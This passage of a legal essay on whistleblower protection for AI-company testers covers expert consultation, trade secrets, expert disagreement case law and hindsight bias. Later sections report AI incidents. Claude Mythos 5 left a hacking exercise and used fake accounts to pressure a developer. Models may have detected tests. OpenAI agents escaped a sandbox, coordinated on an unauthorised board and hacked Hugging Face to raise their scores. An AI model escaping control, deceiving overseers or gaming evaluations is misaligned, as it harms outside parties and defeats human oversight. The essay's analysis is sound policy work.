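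The opinion also addresses the Federal Circuit's objection in White's case that colleagues who agree may simply share a grievance. An expert who doesn't know which company the question is about cannot have a grudge against it and has no lawsuit to win, which is true of few experts hired after a dismissal. Under the specialist peer standard, asking for advice is also a sign of care, though it would not excuse a specialist from checking records that were easy to get. Korashi would probably still have lost if he had consulted another surgeon without reading the patients' files.

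Because the service is anonymous, the worker may never learn the expert's name. Nobody could then check the expert's qualifications or cross-examine them, and a judge would probably give the opinion little weight. A worker who might need the opinion later should ask at the start for an expert willing to be named.

US tax law already has rules for people who rely on professional advice. A taxpayer can avoid some penalties by showing "reasonable cause", and an adviser's opinion can be enough. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court required that the adviser was competent, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer relied on the advice in good faith. An answer from Third Opinion might well meet the first and last conditions, but AIWI's ban on confidential facts makes the second very hard to meet. A court hearing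 a retaliation claim would not have to apply the tax rule, and the worker needs the opinion only as one piece of evidence among several, but any judge would still want to know what the expert had been told.

### When the expert sees no danger

The company's lawyers can ask the worker under oath whether they consulted anyone and what the answer was. No legal privilege protects a conversation with a charity's volunteer expert. *Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court could force the service to hand over any conversations it hasn't yet deleted. Deletion doesn't help much, because the worker still has to testify truthfully. A worker who expects a lawsuit must also keep their own notes, and if a judge finds that they destroyed messages to hide them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the messages would have hurt the worker's case. The worker therefore can't safely discard an unfavourable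 answer, and has to save a copy of a favourable one before AIWI deletes it.

If the expert rejects the concern, the company can argue that the worker's belief was unreasonable and that the worker no longer sincerely held it. The worker has a decent reply to both arguments if the expert lacked important facts. The employee in the running example could say that the expert wrongly assumed the company bans an account after a few failed jailbreaks. Under a test of what a neutral person *could* conclude, one expert's disagreement should not be decisive. The employee would also look more credible if the report included the expert's doubts and the employee's reasons for still being worried.

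Ignoring experts who disagree and asking others until one agrees is much harder to defend. If each expert independently has a 20 percent chance of calling a result alarming, a worker who asks five has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who does. Third Opinion lets workers suggest experts, which makes sense in a field where the worker may know the specialists best, but the company will say the worker hand-picked them. The worker should keep a list of everyone consulted, including those who disagreed.

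Companies may also argue that a worker who had to ask an expert whether a result was serious did not believe that it was. This argument is weak because the worker's belief when reporting is what matters legally, and even doctors who are fairly sure of a diagnosis ask for second opinions.

A service meant to help workers could also become an obligation. Once most careful testers consult an outsider, a company could argue that a reasonable specialist would have done so, and that a worker who didn't was careless. Judges should reject that argument as long as consulting an outsider can get a worker dismissed.

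### Asking without giving secrets away

AIWI tells workers to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and to ask whether that colleague could tell who wrote it. This is sensible, but a specific question about an unusual result may point to the five or six people who know about it. A vague question is safer and gets a vaguer answer. The employee in the running example could choose among questions like these:

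| Question | What it gives away | What the answer could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Are jailbreaks dangerous? | Nothing | Almost nothing, because the expert can only say that it depends |
| How often would a jailbreak that produces usable attack plans have to work before you would delay a release? | Little, if many companies run such tests | A good deal, if the company's records show a higher rate |
| Our unreleased model wrote attack plans in 5 of 500 attempts. Is that serious? | A confidential test result | The most, because the expert judged the actual evidence |

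The middle question is the best choice, and AIWI's guidance encourages questions about such thresholds. Suppose the expert would delay the release if the jailbreak worked more than once in a thousand attempts. The employee can privately compare that limit with the test result. Even 0.3 percent, the bottom of the plausible range for the true rate, would be three times the expert's limit. If the case later reaches a hearing, the employee can present the test records alongside the expert's answer. The company could hardly say that the expert chose the limit to suit the result, because the expert never saw the result.

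An expert's answer to a question that leaves out confidential facts can still be specific enough to count if it includes a limit or a clear condition. Some concerns don't allow such an answer. For example, a tester who suspects that a model behaves differently during tests has no single number to compare with a threshold, and couldn't describe the pattern well without revealing whose model it was.

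### Trade secrets and the outside expert

Federal law gives the employee little protection for showing a trusted university researcher the actual test records. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

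The researcher is neither an official nor an attorney. The employee wants to know whether the model is dangerous, which is different from investigating a crime, and releasing the model may not break any law. The Act covers disclosures made to an official "indirectly", so an employee who later went to an agency could argue that consulting the researcher was an indirect disclosure to that agency. A court might accept that if the researcher had passed the records on. The argument is weak if the researcher only gave an opinion, and it fails if the employee was reassured and never reported anything.

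The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law. A company could still sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds.

Neither S.1792 nor SB 53 lists outside experts among the people who can receive a whistleblower's protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede protected reports, but this would not cover a conversation with an outside expert about whether to report, because that conversation would not be a protected report.

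The consultation could defeat a claim the employee would otherwise win. If a company had always dismissed people for sending test records to outsiders, it would have strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report, however reasonable the concern was. This risk is the best argument for AIWI's strict rule, because an employee whose question contains no secrets needs no immunity and gives the company much less to complain about.

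Congress could solve the problem by protecting confidential conversations with a qualified adviser about whether to make a report. LawAI worries that rivals could use whistleblower law to obtain technical secrets. That concern applies here too, so the law should require advisers to keep what they learn secret and bar anyone with ties to a competitor from advising.

### Going through a lawyer or an official adviser

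For now, a worker who needs an expert to see the real evidence should usually go first to a lawyer, who can then hire the expert. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit held that legal privilege can cover a client's conversations with an accountant who helps the lawyer understand the client's affairs. The court added that privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. An AI worker's lawyer should therefore hire the expert to help answer a legal question, such as whether the law would protect a report.

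This arrangement makes an unfavourable answer much less dangerous for the worker. Federal rules generally prevent the other side from questioning an expert whom a lawyer consulted for a lawsuit but does not call as a witness. The worker can still use a favourable opinion, but would probably have to reveal related conversations, because courts don't let a party disclose the helpful parts of a privileged discussion and hide the rest.

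AIWI offers to connect workers who remain worried with specialist legal organisations, and to introduce the experts to them "where legally permissible". That caution is justified because the trade secret immunity mentions attorneys but not the experts they hire, and even disclosure to an attorney does not guarantee protection. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer's trade secret claim go ahead against an employee who had given company documents to a lawyer, because it was too early to tell whether the immunity applied.

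A government adviser would fit the immunity better. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that an AI whistleblower office include a body to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. They note that a breach of AI rules may not be obvious, for instance when a worker must guess before release whether a system will count as high-risk. They also found that whistleblowers were often under severe stress, which makes it harder to decide a close technical question alone.

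Beri and Baker say in one passage that the body helps workers determine whether they have reasonable cause, and in another that the body determines this itself. The difference matters because, if the body makes the determination, its approval could easily become an unofficial requirement for reporting. Congress could prevent this by making the body's advice inadmissible without the worker's consent, as the Special Counsel's closing letters are.

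At the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, one department advises people in confidence about suspected wrongdoing and a separate one investigates. An American version would need technical staff whom AI workers trusted to understand their concerns. It could appoint outside researchers as part-time government employees, which might also make them "officials" under the trade secrets law. A worker who suspected a violation could then show them the actual test records. Congress would still have to extend that law's immunity to disclosures about dangers that aren't illegal.

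## When qualified experts disagree about the danger

Suppose the employee in the running example asks two outsiders for advice before reporting. Both have spent years defending power networks. One thinks the jailbreak makes a serious attack likely enough to justify stopping the release. The other knows the same facts and would release the model. If the company later dismisses the employee, each side will have a well-qualified witness.

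Lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from a disagreement among qualified experts. One could argue that a worker who takes the losing side of a professional disagreement has not made a protected disclosure. Another could argue that the worker's belief must be reasonable because serious experts share it.

Companies have a fair argument for the first view. People at AI companies argue about risk constantly, and almost any release will seem premature to someone on the safety staff. If everyone who loses such an argument could claim protection, managers might hesitate to overrule or even transfer them. The Federal Circuit warned in White's first appeal that the whistleblower law "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". But protecting the employee restricts the company less than this suggests. The company can still release the model and dismiss the employee for an unrelated reason, as long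 as it doesn't punish the employee for the report.

The second view follows almost directly from the meaning of reasonable belief. If the test is whether a competent person could draw a conclusion from certain evidence, the best proof is that a competent person did draw it from that evidence. An expert's agreement is much weaker proof if the expert has seen later test results, or thinks that AI in general is dangerous but has no opinion on power networks. And in a field with thousands of specialists, a determined lawyer can find two or three who will defend almost any conclusion.

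### The "debatable" rule

US law for federal employees has a rule close to the first view, but it applies only to gross mismanagement. In 2004, when White's case returned to the Federal Circuit, the government argued that criticism of a lawful policy could never be protected unless the policy was a gross waste of money. The court rejected that argument, but White still lost because the court required an error that is "not debatable among reasonable people". Congress had replaced "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement" in 1989, and the court inferred that ordinary differences of opinion should not qualify.

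The court softened the rule in several ways. An employee does not have to show that everyone thought the policy was a mistake because, as the judges wrote, "Not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." A policy that was defensible when officials adopted it may become indefensible but survive through inertia or because nobody wants to admit the error. The court also rejected the board's requirement that the error be "blatant". None of this helped White, whose lawyer conceded at the hearing that reasonable people could disagree about the education standards.

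If the rule applied to warnings of danger, the company in the running example could win by calling one credible expert who would have released the model. Warnings about new dangers would get the least protection, since specialists have had the least time to agree about them. A footnote in the 2004 opinion exempts reports of lawbreaking, because an employee can reasonably believe that someone broke the law even if lawyers could debate it. The footnote doesn't mention danger, and another case had to settle whether the rule applies to warnings of it.

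### Chambers v. Department of the Interior

In late 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department suspended her within days and removed her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that she had made no protected disclosure, because police funding was a "classic policy disagreement" on which reasonable minds might differ.

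The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) because the statute lists danger separately from gross mismanagement, so the "debatable" rule does not apply to it. The court accepted that dividing up a police budget is a management decision and that nearly every such decision leaves someone less safe. But an employee who describes a danger resulting from the decision is doing more than disagreeing with it.

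In place of the rule, the court told the board to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing help show whether a danger is specific, and severity helps show whether it is substantial. The law does not protect a warning of harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions".

One of the board's two members then thought that several of Chambers's statements to the reporter were protected, while the other thought that none were. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that at least one was protected, her statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm was serious, it was already happening and she had identified a cause. Her expertise in public safety also helped show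 that her belief was reasonable. In January 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate her, as Gilbert Employment Law's *Prominent Whistleblower Reinstated* recounts, because the department had not proved that it would have removed her anyway.

Congress has since added a similar distinction to the statute. A complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals lawbreaking, a substantial and specific danger, or another listed wrong. S.1792 includes the statute's phrase about danger but not its category of gross mismanagement, so a court interpreting the bill would have no good reason to apply the "debatable" rule.

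Under *Chambers*, an employer therefore doesn't win merely because its policy is debatable, but the case doesn't settle what happens when experts disagree about the danger itself. Accidents on the parkway had already increased, and Chambers's own supervisor accepted that police staffing could affect traffic safety. An AI company could try to use expert disagreement under the likelihood factor, by arguing that a harm is speculative if half the experts don't expect it.

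That argument is wrong because an uncertain harm isn't necessarily speculative. A harm is speculative if nobody can explain how it would come about. In the running example, both experts can describe the attack step by step and disagree only about how often it would succeed. The worker also only needs to reasonably believe that the harm is likely enough, so a high estimate that an expert backs with good reasons supports the worker on this factor too.

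### Engineers and doctors who disagreed

At least one engineer has lost a case partly on the likelihood factor. Vaughn Standley worked on satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions for the Department of Energy. When his supervisor considered ending funding for a new set of sensors, Standley warned that the country could lose some of its ability to detect explosions. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), the Federal Circuit treated this as a policy dispute. Other senior officials also opposed the sensors, and Standley had not estimated the harm or its likelihood. The decision is not binding precedent, but it suggests that a tester at an AI company would be much safer writing "The jailbreak worked in 5 of 500 attempts, and the attack disabled our replica network" than "this model is not ready".

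Standley lost again in 2022. The opinion, reprinted in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2022), is about whether his managers had perceived him as a whistleblower and adds nothing on how to treat engineers who disagree.

In an older decision, which the 2010 *Chambers* opinion cites with approval, the board protected a warning from an Army designer of body armour. He had said that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for, and that soldiers would be killed or maimed. This case is closer to the running example, because a tester could make much the same complaint if a company had tested its safeguards only against amateurs.

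The best support for the worker comes from a dispute over patient consent. Mark Edenfield was chief of anaesthesia at a veterans' hospital in Tennessee. In 2016 the hospital decided to let nurse practitioners and physician assistants obtain consent for endoscopies. Edenfield objected that the department's handbook reserved this for people authorised to perform the procedure. Four bodies had approved the change, including a board of about twenty physicians.

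In *Edenfield v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022), the Federal Circuit found Edenfield's belief reasonable without deciding who was right. The handbook's definition had two plausible readings. At least two colleagues had read it as Edenfield did, and the department's own witness, a national programme director, admitted that the definition was "open to interpretation". The approvals did not count against Edenfield because he could not have known about them when he first objected.

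Disagreement among professionals therefore helped the employee in *Edenfield*, although it had defeated White's claim. *Edenfield* is harder to apply to a jailbreak, because judges can read a handbook for themselves but would need experts to tell them that a jailbreak has two plausible interpretations. The case is most directly useful to an AI worker who reports that a release breaks a legal rule about testing, if specialists disagree about what the rule requires.

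### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts have long dealt with experts who disagree, because doctors often testify on both sides of a negligence case. John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down firmly, and doctors disagreed about whether it should have done either. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if another body of opinion rejects it. The jury found for the hospital.

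A responsible body can be small. In a 1995 case about spinal surgery, the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of a group of about eleven specialists, although the country had more than a thousand surgeons in the relevant fields.

The House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for example because the expert has not weighed the risks against the benefits. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. His family's case depended on whether every competent doctor who came would have put a tube down his throat. Five experts said yes and three said no. The Lords found the three experts' reasoning defensible, so the family lost.

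*Bolam* protects the person whose judgement is being challenged. An AI company might welcome that protection if it were sued over damage caused by its model, because it could always find a responsible body of engineers who would have released the model. In a retaliation claim, however, the worker's judgement is being challenged, so the worker should benefit when experts disagree. Support from a minority of specialists would then be enough to make the worker's belief reasonable, provided that their reasons stand up to questioning.

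The comparison is weaker in other respects. Without an established profession, an adjudicator in an AI case would have to decide whether eleven researchers who share an opinion count as a school of thought. Doctors in a *Bolam* case also usually describe their regular practice, while the experts in the running example are predicting something that has not happened. On the other hand, a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken operation, which is a reason to be more lenient with the worker than with a surgeon.

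S.1792 also allows disputes over how the company responded to the danger, and *Bolam* could be more useful to the company there. If a responsible body of engineers would have thought the new safeguards sufficient, the company can argue that it responded appropriately. The worker would still need only a reasonable belief that it hadn't.

### United States v. AseraCare

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice care if a doctor certifies that the patient probably has six months or less to live. Former employees of AseraCare, a hospice chain, accused it of enrolling patients who were not dying, and the government took up the case. The government's expert reviewed the records of 223 patients and concluded that 123 had been ineligible. AseraCare's experts disagreed, and the government's expert changed his own mind about some patients between reviews.

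In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors does not make a certification false. The government must show more, for example that the doctor never looked at the patient's records, did not believe the prognosis, or reached one that no reasonable doctor could have reached. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the government had such evidence. The Third Circuit rejected this approach in 2020 and held that a jury may treat a conflicting expert opinion as evidence of falsity.

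The Eleventh Circuit's examples would make a good checklist for judging a worker's belief. An adjudicator could ask whether the employee looked at the available test results, sincerely believed the danger was real, and reached a conclusion that at least some reasonable specialists could reach. If all three are true, the company's expert may show that the belief was wrong, but not that it was unreasonable.

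AseraCare won that point because the government had accused it of making false claims, a charge that can triple the damages. A whistleblower who reports a danger isn't asking anyone to convict the company of fraud. Medicare law also makes the doctor's judgement itself the condition for payment, whereas no US law treats a model as safe because its developer's engineers think it is. The company in the running example therefore cannot use *AseraCare* to argue that its engineers' honest opinion settles whether the danger was real. The decision also doesn't show that the hospice employees' suspicions were unreasonable, since the court was not asked about that.

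Congress could adopt the sensible part of these cases with one sentence saying that disagreement among qualified people does not in itself make a belief in a danger unreasonable. It should not add that an expert's support makes the belief reasonable, because an adjudicator still has to ask what the expert's opinion is based on.

### Results, implications and acceptable risk

Experts who seem to disagree about a danger may disagree about what a test found, what the finding implies for the real world, or how much risk is acceptable. Only the first two are technical questions. An adjudicator who doesn't separate the three questions may let an engineer decide how much risk is acceptable, though engineers have no special authority on that question.

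Disagreements about findings are the easiest to resolve. If one expert says the jailbreak worked five times and another says twice, someone can read the logs or run the test again. Disagreements about implications are harder to resolve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also leaves open whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders. Two experts could therefore accept every number in the running example and still reasonably expect different amounts of damage.

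Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute recently disagreed about the danger in an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute gave the model a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

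According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. An employee who warned that the improvement was an illusion would be taking a reasonable position in an unresolved scientific dispute.

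Experts on networks can estimate the chance of an attack, but they have no special insight into how much a company should spend to protect strangers from it. Suppose the company could fix the safeguards for $2 million, and an attack would do $40 million of damage. On a simple comparison of costs, the repair is worth making if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. If the harm to people who lose heating and hospital care brings the total to $400 million, the repair is worth making at any chance above 0.5 percent.

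The UK Supreme Court recognised this limit in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), when it held that *Bolam* does not determine which risks a doctor must tell a patient about. The doctor knows how likely a complication is, but the patient decides whether to accept the risk. By the same reasoning, an employee who accepts all the company's estimates but thinks it takes too many chances is closer to disagreeing about policy than one who thinks the estimates are wrong. That employee's disclosure may still be protected, because *Chambers* covers dangers that result from policy choices, but it should describe the danger and not just condemn the choice.

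### How divided the experts are

Surveys confirm that specialists disagree about AI risk, but these surveys are a poor guide to any particular case. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

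Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied to the survey. If none of the others shared this concern, the true share could be as low as 6 percent, and if all of them did, as high as 93 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey cannot show where between them the true share falls. It is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

More discussion might not lead the experts to agree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics to spend weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much. Many of the sceptics were professional forecasters rather than AI specialists. Still, if weeks of good-faith argument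 had so little effect, a judge shouldn't expect a few days of cross-examination to produce agreement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, according to Inside Privacy. A worker who warned of this could cite this finding to show that the general worry is respectable. The finding would not show that one company's model poses a specific danger, and a speculative fear is still speculative when many experts share it.

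Reviews of one company's models are more informative. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks from its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed Anthropic's argument.

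In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

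Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

An adjudicator could easily misread this agreement. Suppose an Anthropic employee had warned that the company's alignment tests could not rule out a serious problem. The company could truthfully say that independent experts agreed the risk was low, even though the same experts largely agreed with the employee about the tests' limits. The adjudicator therefore has to compare the experts' reasons, not just their conclusions, with the employee's concern.

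Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such disagreements easier to assess than most company documents would, because it divides its argument into separate claims about what the models can do, whether they are misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may be better at hidden tasks than the company believes. A worker who raised one of these possibilities with evidence could hardly be called unreasonable, since the company itself was unsure about it.

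In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached another mixed verdict, this time on models that speed up AI research. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An employee who had said so in July would have had some support from METR.

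The evidence behind these judgements can be ambiguous even for people who have all of it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall. A dismissed employee who had relied on that evidence would need a court order to show it to an expert. An expert who hadn't seen it might wrongly conclude that the employee had little evidence for the concern.

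### Fifteen percent or one percent

Suppose the two experts in the running example put numbers on their opinions. Both accept that the jailbreak worked in 5 of 500 attempts. The worried expert thinks there is a 15 percent chance that someone will use it to cause major damage within a year, meaning an attack that costs tens of millions of dollars. The sceptical expert puts the chance at 1 percent. They might have reached these figures as follows:

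| | Worried expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks that criminals attempt in a year | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that each attack causes major damage | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of major damage within the year | 15% (1 − 0.995³²) | 1% (1 − 0.999¹⁰) |
| Chance of an attack that costs over $1 billion, if one major attack in 50 is that large | about 0.3% | about 0.02% |

The experts' final estimates differ fifteenfold only because they differ about threefold on the number of attacks and fivefold on how often attacks succeed. Nobody has measured either number. A judge will learn much more by asking for these assumptions than by asking which expert is right. The judge can then check whether the employee had some basis for each assumption, such as a colleague's estimate of how many criminal groups attack power companies.

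Under the federal test of what a disinterested observer *could* conclude, the employee should win. The worried expert has shown how a reasonable person could infer a substantial danger from the test result, and the sceptic's different assumptions do not make that reasoning unsound. The company's best hope is to show that the employee knew a fact that ruled out the worried expert's assumptions, for example that power companies had already fixed the flaw.

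If the test is what the observer *would* conclude, the case is closer, though the employee can still win. An observer with no reason to prefer either expert might settle on the average, 8 percent, and consider that a substantial danger. The employee risks losing only if the observer would side with the sceptic and think a 1 percent chance too small to matter. *Chambers* sets no minimum percentage and makes the severity of the harm part of the test. A 1 percent chance of a city losing power in winter could well be enough, although the company would call it an "improbable" condition.

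The result under the specialist peer standard depends on the employee's speciality. A red-team tester should know what a 1 percent jailbreak rate means but can't be expected to know how many criminals attack power companies. Someone who used to defend those companies' networks would have to justify an estimate of that number. If only three in ten competent testers would share the employee's alarm, the employee might lose under Ganz and Koch's "would" wording but would have a better chance under the Labor Department's version, from *Sylvester*.

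A regulator that forbids releases with more than a 5 percent chance of major damage would have to combine the two forecasts, 15 percent and 1 percent. If it used the simple average, 8 percent, it would stop the release. But many forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply them, and take the square root. The odds here are 3 to 17 and 1 to 99, which combine to about 1 to 24, or 4 percent, so the regulator would allow the release.

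Both methods have serious defenders, and a regulator has to choose one. But tying the employee's protection to the regulator's decision would make it depend on a statistical choice the employee had probably never heard of. The regulator could help far more by telling the adjudicator that both forecasts were credible.

California's SB 53 is the hardest test for the employee because of its $1 billion floor for property damage. The damage must come from a single incident, so losses from several smaller attacks can't be combined. Even the worried expert puts the chance of such an attack at only about 1 in 300. The statute requires the risk to be "material" without giving a percentage, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether 1 in 300 is material for a disaster of that size. The employee would need evidence about the scale of an attack, for instance that it would destroy transformers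 that take a year to replace.

Both experts were also thinking of criminals who use the model as a tool, and such attacks may not count under SB 53. The employee could therefore lose even if the sceptical expert came to agree with the other.

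## Hindsight, delay, independence and errors in screening

The two experts in the running example estimated the chance of a major attack within a year. That year will usually be over before anyone decides the employee's claim, so the adjudicator will know whether an attack happened. Even if the worried expert's estimate of 15 percent was right, no attack would have happened in 85 of every 100 such cases. The adjudicator has to ignore the outcome and consider only the evidence the employee had when reporting.

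### Judging a forecast after the event

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured it by giving 76 Stanford undergraduates a story about a drawbridge. A city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to raise the bridge if ice or debris blocked the river in winter. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee. The others acted as jurors and heard nearly the same evidence, but in their version the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

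Six of the 25 committee members (24 percent) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not doing so. The instructions had told the jurors to use only the information the city had at the time. About half of them also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of the jurors who heard this warning, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

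The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. Still, it gives little reason to hope that jurors will ignore the outcome because a judge tells them that a worker can win even if the model was safe. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the methods that worked in other studies made people write down why things might have gone differently. A judge could ask jurors to do something similar by listing on the verdict form the evidence that existed on the day of the report for and against the worker's belief.

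In a retaliation claim, hindsight bias should help a worker whose warning came true and probably hurts one whose warning didn't. The drawbridge experiment didn't test the second effect, because no group learned that the winter had passed safely. In an earlier experiment that comes closer, students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. They sympathised more with the plaintiff if the search had found nothing than if it had found damning evidence, although what a search finds doesn't affect whether it was legal. People who think a suspicion was unjustified because the search found nothing may well think the same of a tester's warning that didn't come true.

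Judges resist hindsight better when they rule on searches. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews experiments in which judges reached the same conclusions about probable cause whether or not they knew what the police had found. This is encouraging because the Department of Justice has compared a whistleblower's reasonable belief with probable cause. But the review suggests that the judges relied on case law instead of estimating probabilities. Courts have decided a great many cases about searches and almost none about warnings over AI models, so a judge in an AI case would have much less case law to rely on.

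On other questions, judges show hindsight bias as other people do. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, found it in a test of 167 federal magistrate judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment that found it in judges' rulings on negligence. Judges also struggle to ignore information that they know they shouldn't use. In one experiment, 49 percent of Arizona trial judges who read about a sexual assault case convicted the defendant. A second group also read a claim about the complainant's sexual habits that state law excludes. Most of them ruled it inadmissible, but only 20 percent convicted.

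Rachlinski and Wistrich found no sign that judges get better at resisting hindsight bias with experience or specialisation. A Labor Department judge who has heard hundreds of retaliation claims may therefore be as vulnerable to it as a juror hearing their first.

The essay *Hindsight Evidence* defends using outcomes to judge decisions because a bad result can be real evidence of a bad decision. The argument has some force for warnings too, but a disaster is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If disaster follows one in five well-founded warnings but only one in fifty baseless ones, a disaster multiplies by ten the odds that a warning was well founded, while the absence of one lowers them by less than a fifth. An adjudicator who considers outcomes should therefore give almost no weight to the fact that no disaster occurred. If the worker's test records survive, the adjudicator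 can read them and doesn't need to infer anything from the outcome.

An outside expert whom the worker consulted before reporting cannot be biased by hindsight, because nothing has happened yet. A dated answer from such an expert is therefore valuable even if it is brief. A court-appointed expert who sees only the information the worker had is almost as free of hindsight, unless everyone in the field has heard of the incident.

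### The day before and the day after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. They then broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that around 1,200 AI agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

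OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some agents accessing the internet without permission. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which on-call staff traced to the board, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, an outage on the board triggered a security incident. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible ten days after the attack.

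Suppose an engineer who knew about all of these signs wrote to a supervisor on 10 July that the agents might attack an outside company and that the test should stop, and OpenAI fired the engineer that afternoon. If an adjudicator had decided the claim the same day, the company would have had a respectable argument. Its own specialists had looked at the message board two weeks earlier and seen no need to stop. Observers later described the attack as the first real case of a danger that researchers had long worried about, so on 10 July the company could have called the engineer's fear speculative.

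The engineer's claim should still have succeeded. Agents had already reached the internet without permission, and they were sharing messages through an improvised channel during a test of their hacking ability. The engineer could have explained how an attack might come about. The on-call staff had decided whether to stop the test, not whether a competent person could reasonably want to stop it. The claim would have been harder to win under a standard of what an observer *would* conclude, because the only people known to have examined the alert had concluded otherwise.

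By 22 July hardly anyone would have disputed the engineer's concern, even though the engineer's evidence would have been exactly the same. In August OpenAI conceded in a technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair to the on-call staff, but the engineer's lawyer would presumably omit it when quoting the concession.

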